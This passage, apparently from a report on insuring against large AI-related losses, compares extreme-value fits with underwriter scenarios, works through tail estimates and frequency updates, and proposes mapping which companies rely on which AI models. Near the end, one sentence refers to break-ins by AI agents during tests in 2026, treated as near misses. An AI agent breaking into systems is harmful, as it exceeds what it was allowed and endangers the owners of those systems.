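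Defenders of scenarios can argue that extreme-value fits rely on similar judgements. The analyst decides how heavy a tail to allow, whether the process will stay the same, and which events belong in the series. In the extension of the IMF's cyber model, the choice of the tail parameter ξ alone changed one estimate more than a hundredfold. Readers can easily miss these choices because the result looks like a measurement, while an underwriter's "once in 1,000 years" is clearly an opinion.

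The comparison is fair for the far tail but not for common events. Data can show that a fitted curve is wrong about losses that happen every year or two, and a longer record improves the fit. There is no comparable way to check an estimate that a loss will happen once in 1,000 years.

### Using loss data and scenarios together

This difference suggests using loss data for common events and scenarios for rare ones. The expected numbers of large losses from each source add up, so the calculation is the same as before. On its own, the earlier constructed record, with one loss a year above $100 million and ξ at 1, gives a 30-year median of $4.3 billion and a 10% level of $28 billion. Adding the coding-assistant and grid scenarios raises the median to $21 billion and the 10% level to $80 billion. The fraud scenario stays out because the record already contains frauds.

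Some of that increase may come from double counting. The fitted curve already allows for one loss above $20 billion every 200 years, and the scenarios may describe some of the same events. If the analyst uses the curve only up to $20 billion and the scenarios above it, the 10% level falls from $80 billion to $56 billion. Reporting both figures would be sensible, since the record can't show how much the two sources overlap.

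The comparison also helps check the underwriters' frequencies. The scenarios imply a loss above $20 billion about every 48 years, roughly four times the frequency implied by the curve. The underwriters should be able to explain the gap, for example by pointing to a shared dependence that has not yet caused a large loss. If they can't, their frequencies are probably too high.

Analysts can then update the frequencies as years pass. One simple method treats "once in 50 years" as a record of one event in 50 years. After ten more years without an event, the estimate becomes once in 60 years. Ten years without an event would change an estimate of once in 1,000 years only to once in 1,010, but one event in ten years would change it to once in 505. Near misses could help more. After break-ins by AI agents during tests, like those of 2026, underwriters can revise the frequency of a much worse attack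 even if the break-ins caused no large loss.

Estimating losses from shared dependence requires different data. Gen Re recommends that insurers count how many of their customers rely on each provider. A regulator could do the same for a whole economy by recording which companies use which AI models and for what. It could then count how many companies one failure could reach instead of guessing, though the records would not show how likely a model is to fail. They would need frequent updates because companies can change models within months.
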